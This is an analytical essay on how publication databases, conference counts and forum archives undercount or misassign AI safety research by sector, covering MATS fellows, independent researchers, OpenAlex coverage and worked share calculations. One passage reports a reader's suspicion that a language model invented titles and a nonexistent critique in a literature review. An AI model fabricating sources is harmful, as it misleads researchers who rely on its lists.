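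The case for crediting the mentor's employer rests on the mentor's ideas rather than the hours worked. MATS organises its projects into "streams", each with a research agenda led by one or more mentors, and fellows develop their research directions with those mentors. An experienced researcher's choice of question could matter more than several weeks of a beginner's time. An analyst cannot settle this from affiliations or acknowledgements, and so should probably publish both counts.

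Fractional counting by author would often credit MATS with much less than a full paper. MATS lists each research output's authors and identifies the fellows among them. The last column below is calculated as if each fellow's share went entirely to MATS.

| Paper | Authors | Fellows | MATS's fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| *Emergent Misalignment* | 8 | 1 | 13% |
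| *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | 3 | 2 | 67% |

MATS gets five papers here under whole counting and about one and a half under fractional counting. These five are not a random sample, so the ratio may differ for MATS's work as a whole.

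A fellow can also be missing from the data when the author list is very long. OpenAlex's *Authorships* says the database keeps only the first 100 authors listed on each work. That limit rarely affects conference papers, but it could affect large joint reports such as the Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors.

### What MATS reports about its own publications

In spring 2026, MATS reported 527 alumni, more than 200 publications and over 12,300 citations. It had previously reported 446 fellows, more than 150 papers and over 7,400 citations. The 48 papers in the conference count are less than a quarter of the publications MATS reported in 2026.

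Many of the other three-quarters probably either never appeared at the three conferences or had another primary organisation, so their absence doesn't mean that the compilers missed them. MATS also defines its output more broadly, and its list includes an essay on how to distribute wealth once human labour is no longer needed, which is unlikely ever to be a conference paper.

MATS also tracks publications by individual fellows. Its May 2026 analysis, *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, gives figures for nine groups totaling 382 fellows, of whom 215 (56%) had at least one publication. The most recent group had had only about six months to publish, and 12 of its 87 members had done so. Without that group, the share rises to 69%.

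MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and analysed 106 responses. Based on its percentages, about 68 respondents had published something since the fellowship, but only about 35 had a paper at a top-tier conference. A count limited to those conferences would miss about half of the respondents who had published. The survey was voluntary and attracted more engaged and successful alumni, so the share with a top-tier conference paper is probably lower among alumni as a whole.

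The delay before publication makes affiliations less reliable. Fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, and others start new jobs before their papers appear. A fellow who joins Anthropic in the meantime might list "MATS", "Anthropic", both, or a university where they are still a student, so the same research could count as nonprofit, industry or academic work.

Some former fellows have no employer to list as an affiliation on their papers. In an earlier survey of 72 alumni from its first four programmes, MATS found that 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Training fellows and independent researchers are often the same people at different stages, so a count that treats them as separate populations could credit a person's earlier papers to one group and later papers to the other.

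### Programmes run by companies

The conference count's fellowship rule also covers other programmes, including SPAR and Anthropic Fellows. SPAR, like MATS, pairs new researchers with mentors. Anthropic runs Anthropic Fellows, which makes the programme's sector harder to decide.

If an analyst puts all fellowships in a nonprofit category, research that a company pays for and supervises will count as nonprofit. Putting Anthropic Fellows under industry solves that problem but creates an inconsistency, because a paper whose only link to Anthropic is an acknowledgment of the fellowship could then count for Anthropic, even though a paper with one Anthropic co-author would not.

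An analyst could record a training programme and its host separately. Anthropic would be the host of its own fellowship, while MATS would be both programme and host. A reader worried about corporate influence could then include company fellowships in industry's share, and a reader interested in training could count all the programmes together.

### Why fewer papers have a link

In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers were linked to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, the compilers found a link for 150 of the 954 papers whose full text they could retrieve. Nine papers are too few to show much, but the published totals give an approximate figure for the years in between.

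| Years | Safety papers | Linked papers | Linked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 2020–2025 | 1,320 | about 445 | about 34% |
| 2026 | 954 | 150 | 16% |

The compilers describe the linked share as "slightly shrinking", but it appears to have fallen to half its average for 2020 to 2025. They attribute the decline mostly to growth outside the specialist organisations, which is plausible because the total number of safety papers has risen quickly.

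Part of the fall could still come from the method. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations with organisations, for example because a mentor's credit was deep in an appendix. Correcting for this would raise the 2026 share only from about 16% to 17%, so missed affiliations would explain very little of the fall unless the search had become much worse over time.

An out-of-date list could do more damage. New safety organisations appear every year, and the count would show no link for a paper from one that the compilers had not added. Funders also change their names. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, and Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, uses the new name when describing MATS's funding. The compilers report the funder's total under the old name and do not say whether they also searched for the new one. If they did not, they would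 have missed some grants in the 2026 papers.

Misclassified papers would also lower the share. A paper that the model wrongly labelled as safety is unlikely to name a safety organisation. If such errors became more common as more papers studied language models, the linked share would fall even if specialists wrote the same proportion of real safety papers.

### Papers without a link are mostly not independent

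About 800 safety papers from 2026 have no link to a listed organisation or funder. These could include papers from ordinary university groups with government grants and from companies that the compilers left off their list, so the total is not a count of papers by independent researchers.

University researchers probably wrote most of these papers. Most of the organisations in CSET's ranking of AI safety research publishers are universities, although CSET defines the field more broadly. *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020*, which describes a separate database of nearly 4,000 papers, also suggests that academics wrote the vast majority. This is its author's impression rather than a count of affiliations, and the database could favour some groups because it was built by following citations from about 350 initial papers.

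Reading the affiliations on the first pages of 200 randomly chosen unlinked papers would give a much better estimate of the academic share, with a margin of error of at most about 7 percentage points. It would also show how many papers came from unlisted companies and how many had an author who gave "Independent" as an affiliation.

### What happens to an independent author

"Independent researcher" names no organisation, so the right result is an author with no institution and no sector.

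An analyst can easily lose that result in the next step of the calculation. Suppose an independent researcher and a university researcher write a paper together, and the analyst uses fractional counting by author.

| What happens to the independent author | Academia | Industry | Government | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst keeps them as unresolved | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The analyst drops them and rescales | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
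| The database gives them a former employer, a company | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| The software matches them to a local council | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The last row may look far-fetched, but it is what happened to the authors whom OpenAlex placed at Oldham Council.

"Independent" is also an unreliable guide to who supported the work. A MATS fellow might use the label because they have no employer, even though the programme paid their stipend. A company employee might use it for a spare-time project. An analyst who wants to measure independence from AI developers should also check the acknowledgements.

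### Does OpenAlex infer affiliations from earlier papers?

The third row of the table depends on inferring affiliations from earlier papers, which the *AI Index Report 2026* mentions. In another footnote in that edition, Stanford HAI lists "the author's limited publication record" among the reasons an affiliation might be unknown. A short record would matter only if someone were using earlier papers to fill the gap.

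In its current documentation, OpenAlex describes a different process, in which an author's institutions come from the affiliation text on the work itself and no step uses the author's previous papers. OpenAlex doesn't say there whether it ever inferred institutions from previous papers.

The gaps in OpenAlex are better evidence of whether it infers affiliations from authors' earlier papers. When van Eck and colleagues checked Leiden University publications using data from August 2024, most of those OpenAlex had missed lacked affiliation text. Many of the authors must have had earlier papers that named Leiden, so routine inference should have filled at least some of these gaps. OpenAlex's coverage of recent Elsevier articles also collapsed in late 2025, which would be hard to explain if the database could copy affiliations from older articles.

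OpenAlex therefore very probably does not infer affiliations in this way now, and probably did not routinely in 2024. Stanford HAI may have relied on an older description of the database, or filled in missing affiliations itself using OpenAlex's author profiles.

Inferring affiliations from earlier papers would also treat independent researchers unevenly. Someone who had left a university would still be counted as academic, but a new researcher with no earlier papers would stay unknown. Without inference, both would be classified as unknown, which is less informative about their careers but more accurate about their current affiliation.

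### Counting independent researchers

No one seems to have published a count of alignment papers by independent researchers. Work on other fields shows that such a count is possible, though difficult. Leiden Madtrics' *Independent researchers*, a January 2025 account of an exploratory study, finds that OpenAlex has more records with an independent author than Web of Science or Scopus. A separate search of Web of Science found only 3,357 documents by unaffiliated or voluntary researchers in a database of tens of millions of publications.

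The Leiden Madtrics study covered only the social sciences and humanities from 2010 onwards, so its results may not carry over to alignment. The team first found articles that listed an independent author, then collected everything else those authors had published. The number of independent researchers seemed to be growing, but the team could not tell whether the increase was real or came from a change in how databases recorded affiliations.

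Many of these researchers started at a research organisation, and some moved back and forth between organisations and independent work. Others usually had an affiliation but occasionally published without one, and some were independent throughout their careers. Only a minority kept their employment history up to date on ORCID, a registry of researchers, so ORCID could not reliably fill the gaps. Analysts should therefore count independent authorships paper by paper rather than give each person a permanent label.

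A similar study of alignment could use OpenAlex, where users can search the original affiliation text for phrases such as "independent researcher", "independent scholar" and "unaffiliated". According to OpenAlex, users can also list the distinct affiliation strings, with the number of works for each and the institutions that the software chose. This list would show any independent researchers whom the software had assigned to a real organisation. Searching for "independent" alone would return false matches, such as Independent University, Bangladesh.

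Such a search would find only authors who describe themselves in one of these ways. It would miss anyone who leaves the affiliation blank or whose affiliation never reached OpenAlex. For conference papers, searching the first pages directly would be better. The compilers of the conference count have already retrieved the full text of about 2,300 safety papers, so they could add "independent researcher" to their search terms with little extra work.

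## Work posted only on arXiv, forums and organisations' websites

Even with "independent researcher" added to the search terms, the search would find only people whose papers a conference accepted. Much alignment research is published elsewhere. OpenAlex usually indexes arXiv papers, but often without their authors' affiliations. Forum posts and reports on organisations' websites are mostly missing from OpenAlex, so better affiliation matching can't add them to the statistics.

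### Papers only on arXiv

Stanford HAI's AI Index counts arXiv papers as repository publications. For 2024, it lists about 257,900 AI publications, including about 124,000 in journals, 62,500 in repositories and 62,000 at conferences. A count limited to journals and conferences would therefore omit the repository publications, which are roughly a quarter of the total.

Some of those 62,500 repository items will be counted as journal or conference papers in later editions. Stanford HAI warns that the latest year may reflect a lag, since papers often appear on arXiv before a journal or conference publishes them. The latest year therefore tends to have too many repository items and too few conference papers, which a reader could easily mistake for a trend towards preprints.

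OpenAlex also lacks many older arXiv papers. Miura (2025) estimated in a message to an OpenAlex forum that about 24% of arXiv's computer science papers were missing, compared with under 2% for most other preprint servers. Most of the missing papers were from 2007 to 2021. Miura wondered whether they were missing because arXiv only began assigning DOIs, the permanent identifiers that OpenAlex relies on, around 2022.

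The gap should affect recent alignment papers much less, but it could distort growth rates. Suppose researchers posted 100 alignment papers on arXiv in 2021 and 300 in 2024. If OpenAlex lacked 24 of the earlier papers and none of the later ones, a threefold increase would look almost fourfold. Miura's estimate dates from November 2025, so OpenAlex may have added some of the missing papers since.

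For papers that do reach OpenAlex, the main problem is obtaining the authors' affiliations. Authors normally print them in the PDF, but *How Does Author Affiliation Affect Preprint Citation Count?* (2022) noted that arXiv does not offer easy access to them as data. The study used 53,240 preprints from bioRxiv, a biology server where affiliations are easy to access.

Nobody seems to have published the share of arXiv records in OpenAlex that have affiliations, but indirect evidence suggests the share is low. Leiden University had already had problems with preprints that lacked affiliation text, and COMET described its February 2026 release as the first open affiliation data for the whole of arXiv.

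For that release, COMET also searched ROR for an organisation matching each affiliation. An analyst could now use COMET's data to look up the alignment papers that have no institution in OpenAlex, and count how many came from universities whose names OpenAlex never received and how many from organisations that ROR does not list.

### Forum posts

The Alignment Forum is a discussion site for alignment researchers and is closely linked to LessWrong, a larger forum with many posts on AI. Posts on either site range from short notes to full papers with experiments.

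Ordinary blog and forum posts don't normally appear in OpenAlex, because they have no record in the sources it harvests. OpenAlex also gives every work one type from a fixed list, which includes "preprint" and "report" but has no type for blog or forum posts.

Alignment researchers nevertheless cite posts alongside papers. The reference list of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), an arXiv paper, includes at least five posts from the two forums, the oldest from 2019 and the newest from April 2026. It also includes posts from the Anthropic and Redwood Research blogs and an essay on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's website. A database that leaves out posts therefore omits some of the work this paper builds on.

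Even if OpenAlex started harvesting the forums, many of the posts would have no sector. People often post under usernames and don't state an employer, so someone would have to identify them and find out where they worked at the time.

### Reports on websites, and what a DOI changes

OpenAlex does not search the web for unregistered reports, so it treats a report that exists only on an organisation's website much like a forum post, even if the report is 100 pages long and a government institute wrote it. This is true even though Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, puts OpenAlex at over 464 million works and thinks only Google Scholar might match it.

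Google Scholar crawls websites, so it may list a PDF that has no DOI. This is useful for finding a particular report but is of little use for sector statistics, because Google Scholar does not sort papers by their authors' sectors. Neither the AI Index nor CSET's Almanac uses it as a source.

Organisations can get their reports into OpenAlex by depositing them in an existing repository or running their own. The OpenAlex page *Repositories* explains that OpenAlex's software checks about 5,000 repository feeds, large and small, every day, and that a repository's managers can ask by email to join. A five-person lab would find it far easier to use an existing repository that issues DOIs.

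Blog posts can have DOIs. For example, an archive of science blogs holds a copy, with a DOI, of Haupka's blog post comparing OpenAlex before and after the Walden rewrite. A similar archive for alignment posts would complete the first of the five steps between a piece of work and a sector share.

The other four steps, from recording affiliations to counting, would remain. The analyst must also include the right types of work, because a filter that keeps only articles and preprints would remove anything OpenAlex classes as a report.

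A DOI can even create a duplicate. If a repository gives its own DOI to a paper that a publisher has already registered, and the repository's record does not include the publisher's DOI, OpenAlex treats the paper as two separate works. The same could happen if a lab registers a DOI for a report and later publishes the report at a conference, unless someone adds the publisher's DOI to the repository's record.

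The date of the deposit also matters. When OpenAlex switched to Walden in November 2025, it added over 190 million works from DataCite and thousands of repositories. OpenAlex's *xpac* explains that search results exclude this "expansion pack" by default because its data quality is generally lower. At the time of that guidance, the database had about 278 million works without the pack and over 470 million with it.

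At the switch, OpenAlex put repository records that matched no existing work into the expansion pack, but it puts newer ones into the main collection. If a nonprofit deposited 20 reports in 2024 and another 20 in 2026, a default search might find only the second 20, and the nonprofit would appear to have started publishing in 2026. Anyone who counts reports over time should include the expansion pack and then check for duplicates.

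### Individual works and the counts that include them

The table lists several recent works on alignment that show how much the place of publication matters. It covers only the version at the stated location, since some may also have appeared elsewhere.

| Work | Location | In OpenAlex? | In the count of conference papers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, May 2026 | arXiv | Yes | Only if one of the three conferences accepts it |
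| Redwood Research post, April 2026 | The nonprofit's blog | No | No |
| Post by Anthropic researchers | The company's Alignment Science Blog | No | No |
| *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, April 2025 | Joe Carlsmith's website | No | No |
| *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, February 2025 | LessWrong | No | No |
| Short note by Charlie Griffin, April 2026 | Alignment Forum | No | No |

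The first paper could appear in the AI Index once an edition covers 2026, if the classifier labels it as AI. The sector chart would include it only if OpenAlex listed an affiliation for at least one author. CSET's Almanac also draws on arXiv, but might exclude the paper if the Almanac's model classified it as a theoretical argument or a research agenda.

Likewise, none of these counts will include a report that METR or the UK AI Security Institute posts only on its own website. OpenAlex and CSET can index the report if it is also on arXiv, but the usual problems with affiliations then apply. An organisation's apparent output can therefore depend as much on how often it posts on arXiv as on how much research it does.

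Companies such as Anthropic lose work in this way too, so adding web publications to a count would not necessarily raise the nonprofit share.

### How much work is on forums and blogs

The best-known attempt to measure this, Kirchner and colleagues' *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), is now more than four years old. It drew on many kinds of sources, including 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, 1,326 from blogs and 707 papers from arXiv. The forum supplied 51% of the items from these three sources, and arXiv supplied 17%. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv, so a count that leaves out the forum underrepresents theoretical work.

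About half of the respondents to a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues regarded the Alignment Forum as their main platform for sharing research, according to the LessWrong post *Unintentional AI safety research*. People who use the forum were probably more likely to answer the survey, so the share among all alignment researchers may have been lower.

These proportions probably no longer hold. The three large machine-learning conferences accepted 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022, and two of them accepted 999 in 2026 alone. Forum posts may have increased too, but they would have had to grow extraordinarily fast to keep pace.

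The number of items is also a crude measure of the amount of research. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the forum version of the Kirchner study, identifies six researchers with more than 60 articles each. Someone who posts every week can produce more items than a team that spends a year on one paper. The forum version also describes an apparent fall in recent arXiv papers, caused by an error in the data. The team corrected the published dataset, but the error is a reason for caution about trends in hand-built collections.

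For more recent evidence, the best source is the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a LessWrong post and website by Arb Research. It covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025 and sorts it into research agendas, such as control or debate. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the team gathered candidates from:

- all arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract
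- all papers by about 120 safety researchers
- all Alignment Forum posts, and all LessWrong posts under the heading "AI"
- other people's lists of links, Twitter, and several conference and workshop pages.

A language model filtered the links, and people then checked the remaining ones by hand. The team started with about 3,300 candidates and included about 800 links in the review. The outputs listed under each agenda and company add up to 826, although some works could appear more than once.

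The review has no breakdown by venue. Its candidate links are public, so anyone could produce a rough breakdown by sorting them by web address. This would overstate the amount of work that is only on arXiv, because a paper the team found there may also have appeared at a conference.

Comparing topics gives some idea of what conferences leave out. The review lists 22 outputs on control in a single year, while the count of conference papers includes 9 from eight years. For agent foundations, which is theoretical work on what goals and agency are, the review lists 10 outputs in a year and the conference count includes 27 in total. These comparisons are inexact because the two projects sort papers differently and the review includes some conference papers, but the difference for control is too large to dismiss easily.

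The review is much less useful for measuring growth. It had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The team estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have raised 200 links to about 290 by 2025. The team says it "looked harder", which probably explains much of the remaining increase. However, the 20% estimate could be too low for publications, since safety papers at the three conferences roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025.

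Beyond its starting list, *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020* considered only papers that cited at least three of those on the list. It acknowledges that this citation-based method underrepresents blog posts and other work that is not on arXiv.

### Whether to count posts

The argument against counting posts is that their quality varies widely and many later become papers. Kirchner and colleagues found uneven quality and cross-posting in their corpus. Giving a short note the same weight as a conference paper would make the total hard to interpret, and counting a post and its later paper separately would make it too high.

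The *Shallow review* has had quality problems. A reader whose comment refers to AE Studio's research as "our work" reported that three of the company's listed outputs had correct links but apparently invented titles. The reader also said that one listed critique did not seem to exist, and suspected that a language model had made it up. A database that copied the list would have copied these errors. The errors remained even though the team had asked 10 friends in the field to review the draft and 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

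Leaving out every post excludes too much, though. The AI Index includes arXiv papers that no journal or conference has reviewed, so it does not require peer review. If a researcher posts the same study on arXiv and on the Alignment Forum, only the arXiv version counts, for reasons unrelated to the study's quality.

One remedy is a quality threshold, which someone has to set. The *TAI safety bibliographic database*, an earlier list of research on the safety of transformative AI, selected papers by topic because their importance and quality were "too hard for us to assess". The Shallow review relies on its team's judgement, which takes about two hours per entry, and the team expects the field to eventually become too large to cover by hand.

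Filtering posts by citations would take less work. An analyst could count a post only if, say, three arXiv papers cite it, much as the Claude-built collection required three citations to its starting papers. This would remove most short notes and keep the posts that other researchers use. It would also favour authors who already have many readers and exclude nearly everything from the past few months, so I would be wary of using it for the latest year.

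Merging a paper's versions avoids counting it twice. According to OpenAlex's *Works Overview*, the database tries to combine an arXiv preprint and its published version into one work, first by shared identifiers and then by title and authors. *PreprintResolver* (2023) describes a tool that takes a paper's arXiv number and searches four literature databases for a published version. Neither method matches every preprint to its published version. The AI Index's venue figures for 2024 add up to about 263,900, which is 6,000 more than its total, possibly because it counts some publications under two kinds of venue.

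Forum posts are harder to merge because titles change. The Kirchner study's forum and arXiv titles share almost no words apart from "alignment research", so software that compared titles would probably treat them as two studies. Titles change even between versions of a conference paper. The compilers of the conference count could not retrieve 45 safety papers from ICML 2026 because the papers' titles had changed significantly before final publication.

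An analyst also has to decide which version's affiliations to keep, since an author may have changed employer between versions. The earlier version is a better guide to who supported the research, but the later one may list more authors and more complete affiliations. The analyst could keep both and state which one determines the sector.

The most practical remedy is to merge the duplicates that are easy to find and then report a separate count for each publication route. Suppose a year's alignment research consists of 100 journal and conference papers, 60 papers only on arXiv, 40 reports only on websites and 200 forum posts. If a stricter threshold excluded 150 of the posts, a single total would fall from 400 to 250. With separate counts, only the forum count would change, and readers who distrust forum posts could ignore it.

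## What the gaps do to academic and industry shares

These counts miss work by companies as well as by nonprofits, so it isn't obvious which sectors' shares the gaps inflate. That depends on what proportion of each sector's work a database finds. Some studies avoid part of the problem by comparing only companies and universities.

### Five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* compares Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Its sample has 9,439 papers on generative AI, of which 1,178 concern safety and reliability. The 2026 journal version in *IEEE Access* reports the same totals.

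Most of the papers come from OpenAlex, which the team searched using the institutions' ROR identifiers. OpenAlex had no Anthropic papers, so the team also collected papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. The team did not do the same for the universities, so a post on Anthropic's website could count while a similar post by a Berkeley group could not.

After the adjustment for authorship, companies account for 37% of the safety papers and 30% of all papers. (The earlier figure of 29% leaves out the safety papers.) Safety makes up about 17% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. The companies' safety work concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' deal with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance and misinformation.

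Leaving out nonprofits and governments doesn't affect these figures for what each group works on, or the ratio of company to university papers. But the companies' 37% is their share of company and university papers combined, not of all safety research. If nonprofits and government institutes had written another 200 safety papers, the companies' share of the total would be 29% and the universities' would fall from 63% to 49%.

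Some of the study's conclusions go further than its sample allows. It describes AI governance research as highly concentrated in a few companies, but a sample of 11 institutions chosen for their prominence can't show how concentrated the whole field is. Nonprofits or safety institutes might also be working on topics that companies and universities neglect, so those topics aren't necessarily gaps in research.

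The missing universities probably affect the ratio between academia and industry more than the missing nonprofits do. The five companies include several leading AI developers, whereas six American universities represent all of academia. Adding Tsinghua University and the Technical University of Munich, both among CSET's ten leading publishers of AI safety research, would raise the academic share.

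Nonprofit researchers can appear in the sample as co-authors, but the study gives them no credit. People outside the 11 institutions account for up to two-fifths of the safety papers' authorship. The study also assigns each author only one affiliation, using one on its list where possible, so a Berkeley professor who also works at a nonprofit lab counts entirely for Berkeley. This rule could affect some prominent researchers, because *What holds AI safety together* finds that a small group of people with several affiliations holds the field's co-authorship network together.

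The citation figures are even more sensitive to missing records. The study's data lacked the final version of a 2022 OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total in the study, 17,709, by nearly three-quarters.

### What counts as industry research

In a 2023 *Science* article, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson counted any paper with at least one company co-author as industry research. By this broad definition, industry's share of papers at leading AI conferences rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy introduces the article in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*.

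That rise seems to have ended soon afterwards. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among the empirical papers, the share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since declined. The classification has only two categories, "solely academia" and "at least one industry author". A paper written entirely at a nonprofit fits neither, though it would presumably be counted under academia.

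*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, counting a reference as industry-affiliated if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work for one. A paper with one company author out of four is industry research under Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson's definition but not under this one.

Industry's share is lower still when measured by funding. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), industry funded 0.6% of papers at top AI conferences in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. The recent fall does not necessarily mean industry is less involved in AI research, according to the study.

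Even under one definition of industry, a nonprofit can be counted as either academia or industry. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) classified the affiliations on 20,549 papers from two conferences. If the software matched an organisation to ROR, the study treated it as industry only if its ROR type was "company". Nonprofits and government bodies matched to ROR therefore count as academia.

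For organisations that their software could not match, they used three automatic methods:

- The first looked up the name on a prepared list. If the name was not there, it counted as academic only if it contained a term such as "Universi", "School" or "Dept.", and otherwise as industry.
- The second searched Google for the name and looked for .edu, .ac or .gov addresses among the top three results.
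- The third was a model trained on organisations with known types.

People checked an organisation by hand only when the three methods disagreed, which took about 35 hours for 1,842 institutions. A nonprofit lab could therefore count as academia if it has a ROR record and as industry if it doesn't.

### How coverage changes a share

Coverage is the chance that a database indexes a piece of work and matches its affiliation to an organisation. If *s* is a sector's true share and *c* is its coverage, the share that an analyst measures is

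*s* × *c* ÷ (the sum of *s* × *c* over all sectors)

The denominator is the field's average coverage, so the measured share is too high for sectors with above-average coverage and too low for sectors with below-average coverage. The table applies the formula to an invented field with 100 outputs.

| Sector | True outputs | Coverage | Counted outputs | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 40 | 95% | 38 | 60% |
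| Industry | 25 | 60% | 15 | 24% |
| Nonprofit | 20 | 40% | 8 | 13% |
| Government | 5 | 40% | 2 | 3% |
| Independent | 10 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| All | 100 | 63% | 63 | 100% |

Academia appears to produce 60% of the research when it produces 40%. The count misses 10 of industry's 25 outputs, yet industry's measured share is 24%, close to the true 25%, only because its coverage is close to the average. An analyst who compared the measured industry share with a reliable outside estimate could wrongly conclude that the data were sound.

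Dropping the other sectors makes the industry figure less accurate. In a comparison of academia and industry alone, academia has 38 of the 53 counted outputs, or 72%, when its true share is 62%. Industry's share is 28% instead of 38%. These errors arise because the database finds academic work more reliably than company work, and the coverage of nonprofits doesn't affect them.

The coverage figures are invented, but large differences exist in practice. Van Eck and colleagues estimated that OpenAlex included 88% of Leiden University's publications, whereas *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found no Anthropic publications in OpenAlex. Coverage also varies within a sector, so a single figure for industry can obscure the absence of one company's work.

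The measured nonprofit share can stay the same while the number of unknowns varies widely. Suppose a database matches eight of the 20 nonprofit outputs. If it indexes 10 of them, two appear as unknown, and if it indexes 16, eight do. The measured nonprofit share is 13% either way. A low unknown share is therefore weak evidence of good coverage. The ranges calculated earlier for the AI Index have the same limit, because they allow for unmatched publications but not for work that OpenAlex never indexed.

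An analyst can correct the shares by dividing each sector's count by its coverage. To estimate coverage for nonprofits, they could list 100 outputs from nonprofits' websites and check how many have a matched affiliation. If 40 did, the estimate would be 40%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the eight counted nonprofit outputs could represent anywhere from 16 to 27 actual ones. The method doesn't work for independent researchers, because their count is zero and dividing it by any coverage rate still gives zero.

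### When the bias reverses

Academic coverage is not always high, as the missing affiliations after OpenAlex's 2025 rewrite showed. The next table shows how the measured shares change as academic coverage falls and everything else stays the same.

| Academic coverage | Academia, all sectors | Industry, all sectors | Academia, compared with industry alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 24% | 72% |
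| 60% | 49% | 31% | 62% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 57% |
| 30% | 32% | 41% | 44% |
| True share | 40% | 25% | 62% |

When academic coverage is 30%, academia's measured share is too low both among all sectors and compared with industry alone. At 50%, it is too high among all sectors but still too low compared with industry alone. This happens whenever academic coverage is between about 42%, the average for the other sectors together, and 60%, industry's coverage. Two charts made from the same database can therefore err in opposite directions, one overstating academia's share and the other understating it.

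Changes in coverage can also create false trends. If academic coverage fell from 95% to 50% between two years, industry's measured share would rise from 24% to 33% even if who did the research had not changed.

Misclassification can add to these errors or hide them. Suppose academic coverage is 95% again, but the analyst labels all the nonprofits as companies. Industry's measured share rises from 24% to 37%. In the comparison with industry alone, academia now has 38 of 61 outputs, or 62%, which matches its true share because the missing company papers and the wrongly added nonprofit papers nearly cancel out.

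If the analyst instead follows Yamauchi and Katsurai's rule for organisations with a ROR record, the counted nonprofit and government outputs become academic. Academia's measured share is then 76% and industry's 24%, so the way a fairly small sector is classified can affect the shares as much as a large loss of data.

### Measuring the gap on arXiv

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, provide rare evidence on how coverage differs between sectors. They collected arXiv papers in the artificial intelligence category from 2021 to 2025 and took affiliations from OpenAlex, or from arXiv's web version if OpenAlex did not have the paper. A language model labelled each paper as academic, industry, mixed or unknown, using authors' email domains when it could not identify an institution from the affiliations.

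Of the 44,832 papers from 2025, 16,462 (37%) remained unknown. Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of these by hand and classed 62% as academic, 8% as industry and 30% as mixed. They then divided all the unknown papers in those proportions.

| Papers from 2025 | Originally identified | Share of identified papers | Share after adding the unknown papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 18,335 | 65% | 64% |
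| Industry only | 2,594 | 9% | 9% |
| Mixed | 7,441 | 26% | 28% |

The unknown papers barely change the shares because coverage was similar for all three groups: about 64% for academic papers, 66% for industry papers and 60% for mixed ones. This is much more even than in the invented field. However, every paper in the study was already on arXiv, so these figures cover only the matching of affiliations, not work that appears only on a company's website.

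Growth rates are less stable than shares. In the original data, industry-only papers grew by 36% from 2024 to 2025 and academic papers by 22%. With the unknown papers added, industry-only papers grew by 20% and academic papers by 33%. The adjustment reverses which sector grew faster that year, although Maganur and Kejriwal describe the growth patterns as robust to it.

The adjusted growth rates are not very reliable either. They depend on finding seven industry papers in the 2024 sample of 50 and four in the 2025 sample, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Checking several hundred unknown papers a year would make the rates much more reliable.

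The study has no category for nonprofits, and none of the six prompts that Maganur and Kejriwal tested mentions them. When the model relies on email domains, it classifies .gov and .mil as academic and .com, .ai and .io as industry, while some .org addresses stay unknown. The nonprofit FAR.AI could therefore count as industry because its web address ends in .ai. Every paper in the hand-checked samples is also labeled academic, industry or mixed, so any nonprofit or independent work in them must be in one of those groups.

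### Counting people instead of papers

Headcounts avoid many of these problems because they include researchers regardless of where or whether they publish. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post, estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. A later version gives 489 for the non-technical group.

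The post lists staff by organisation but gives no totals by sector. Sorting the technical organisations that were active in 2025 gives approximately these figures:

| Sector | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 131 | 22% |
| Industry | 163 | 27% |
| Government | 51 | 8% |
| Nonprofits, training programmes and others | 259 | 43% |

A few of the small organisations are hard to classify, but reclassifying them would change the shares by only a few percentage points. A comparison of companies and universities leaves out the largest group. Between those two sectors, companies have 55% of the staff but 37% of the safety papers in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*.

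The academic figure is almost certainly too low. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group, estimated that it had 18 full-time equivalents on technical work, while the post lists 10. If every academic group were undercounted to the same degree, academia would have about 236 full-time equivalents. Its share of the combined academic and industry total would rise from 45% to 59%, making it larger than industry.

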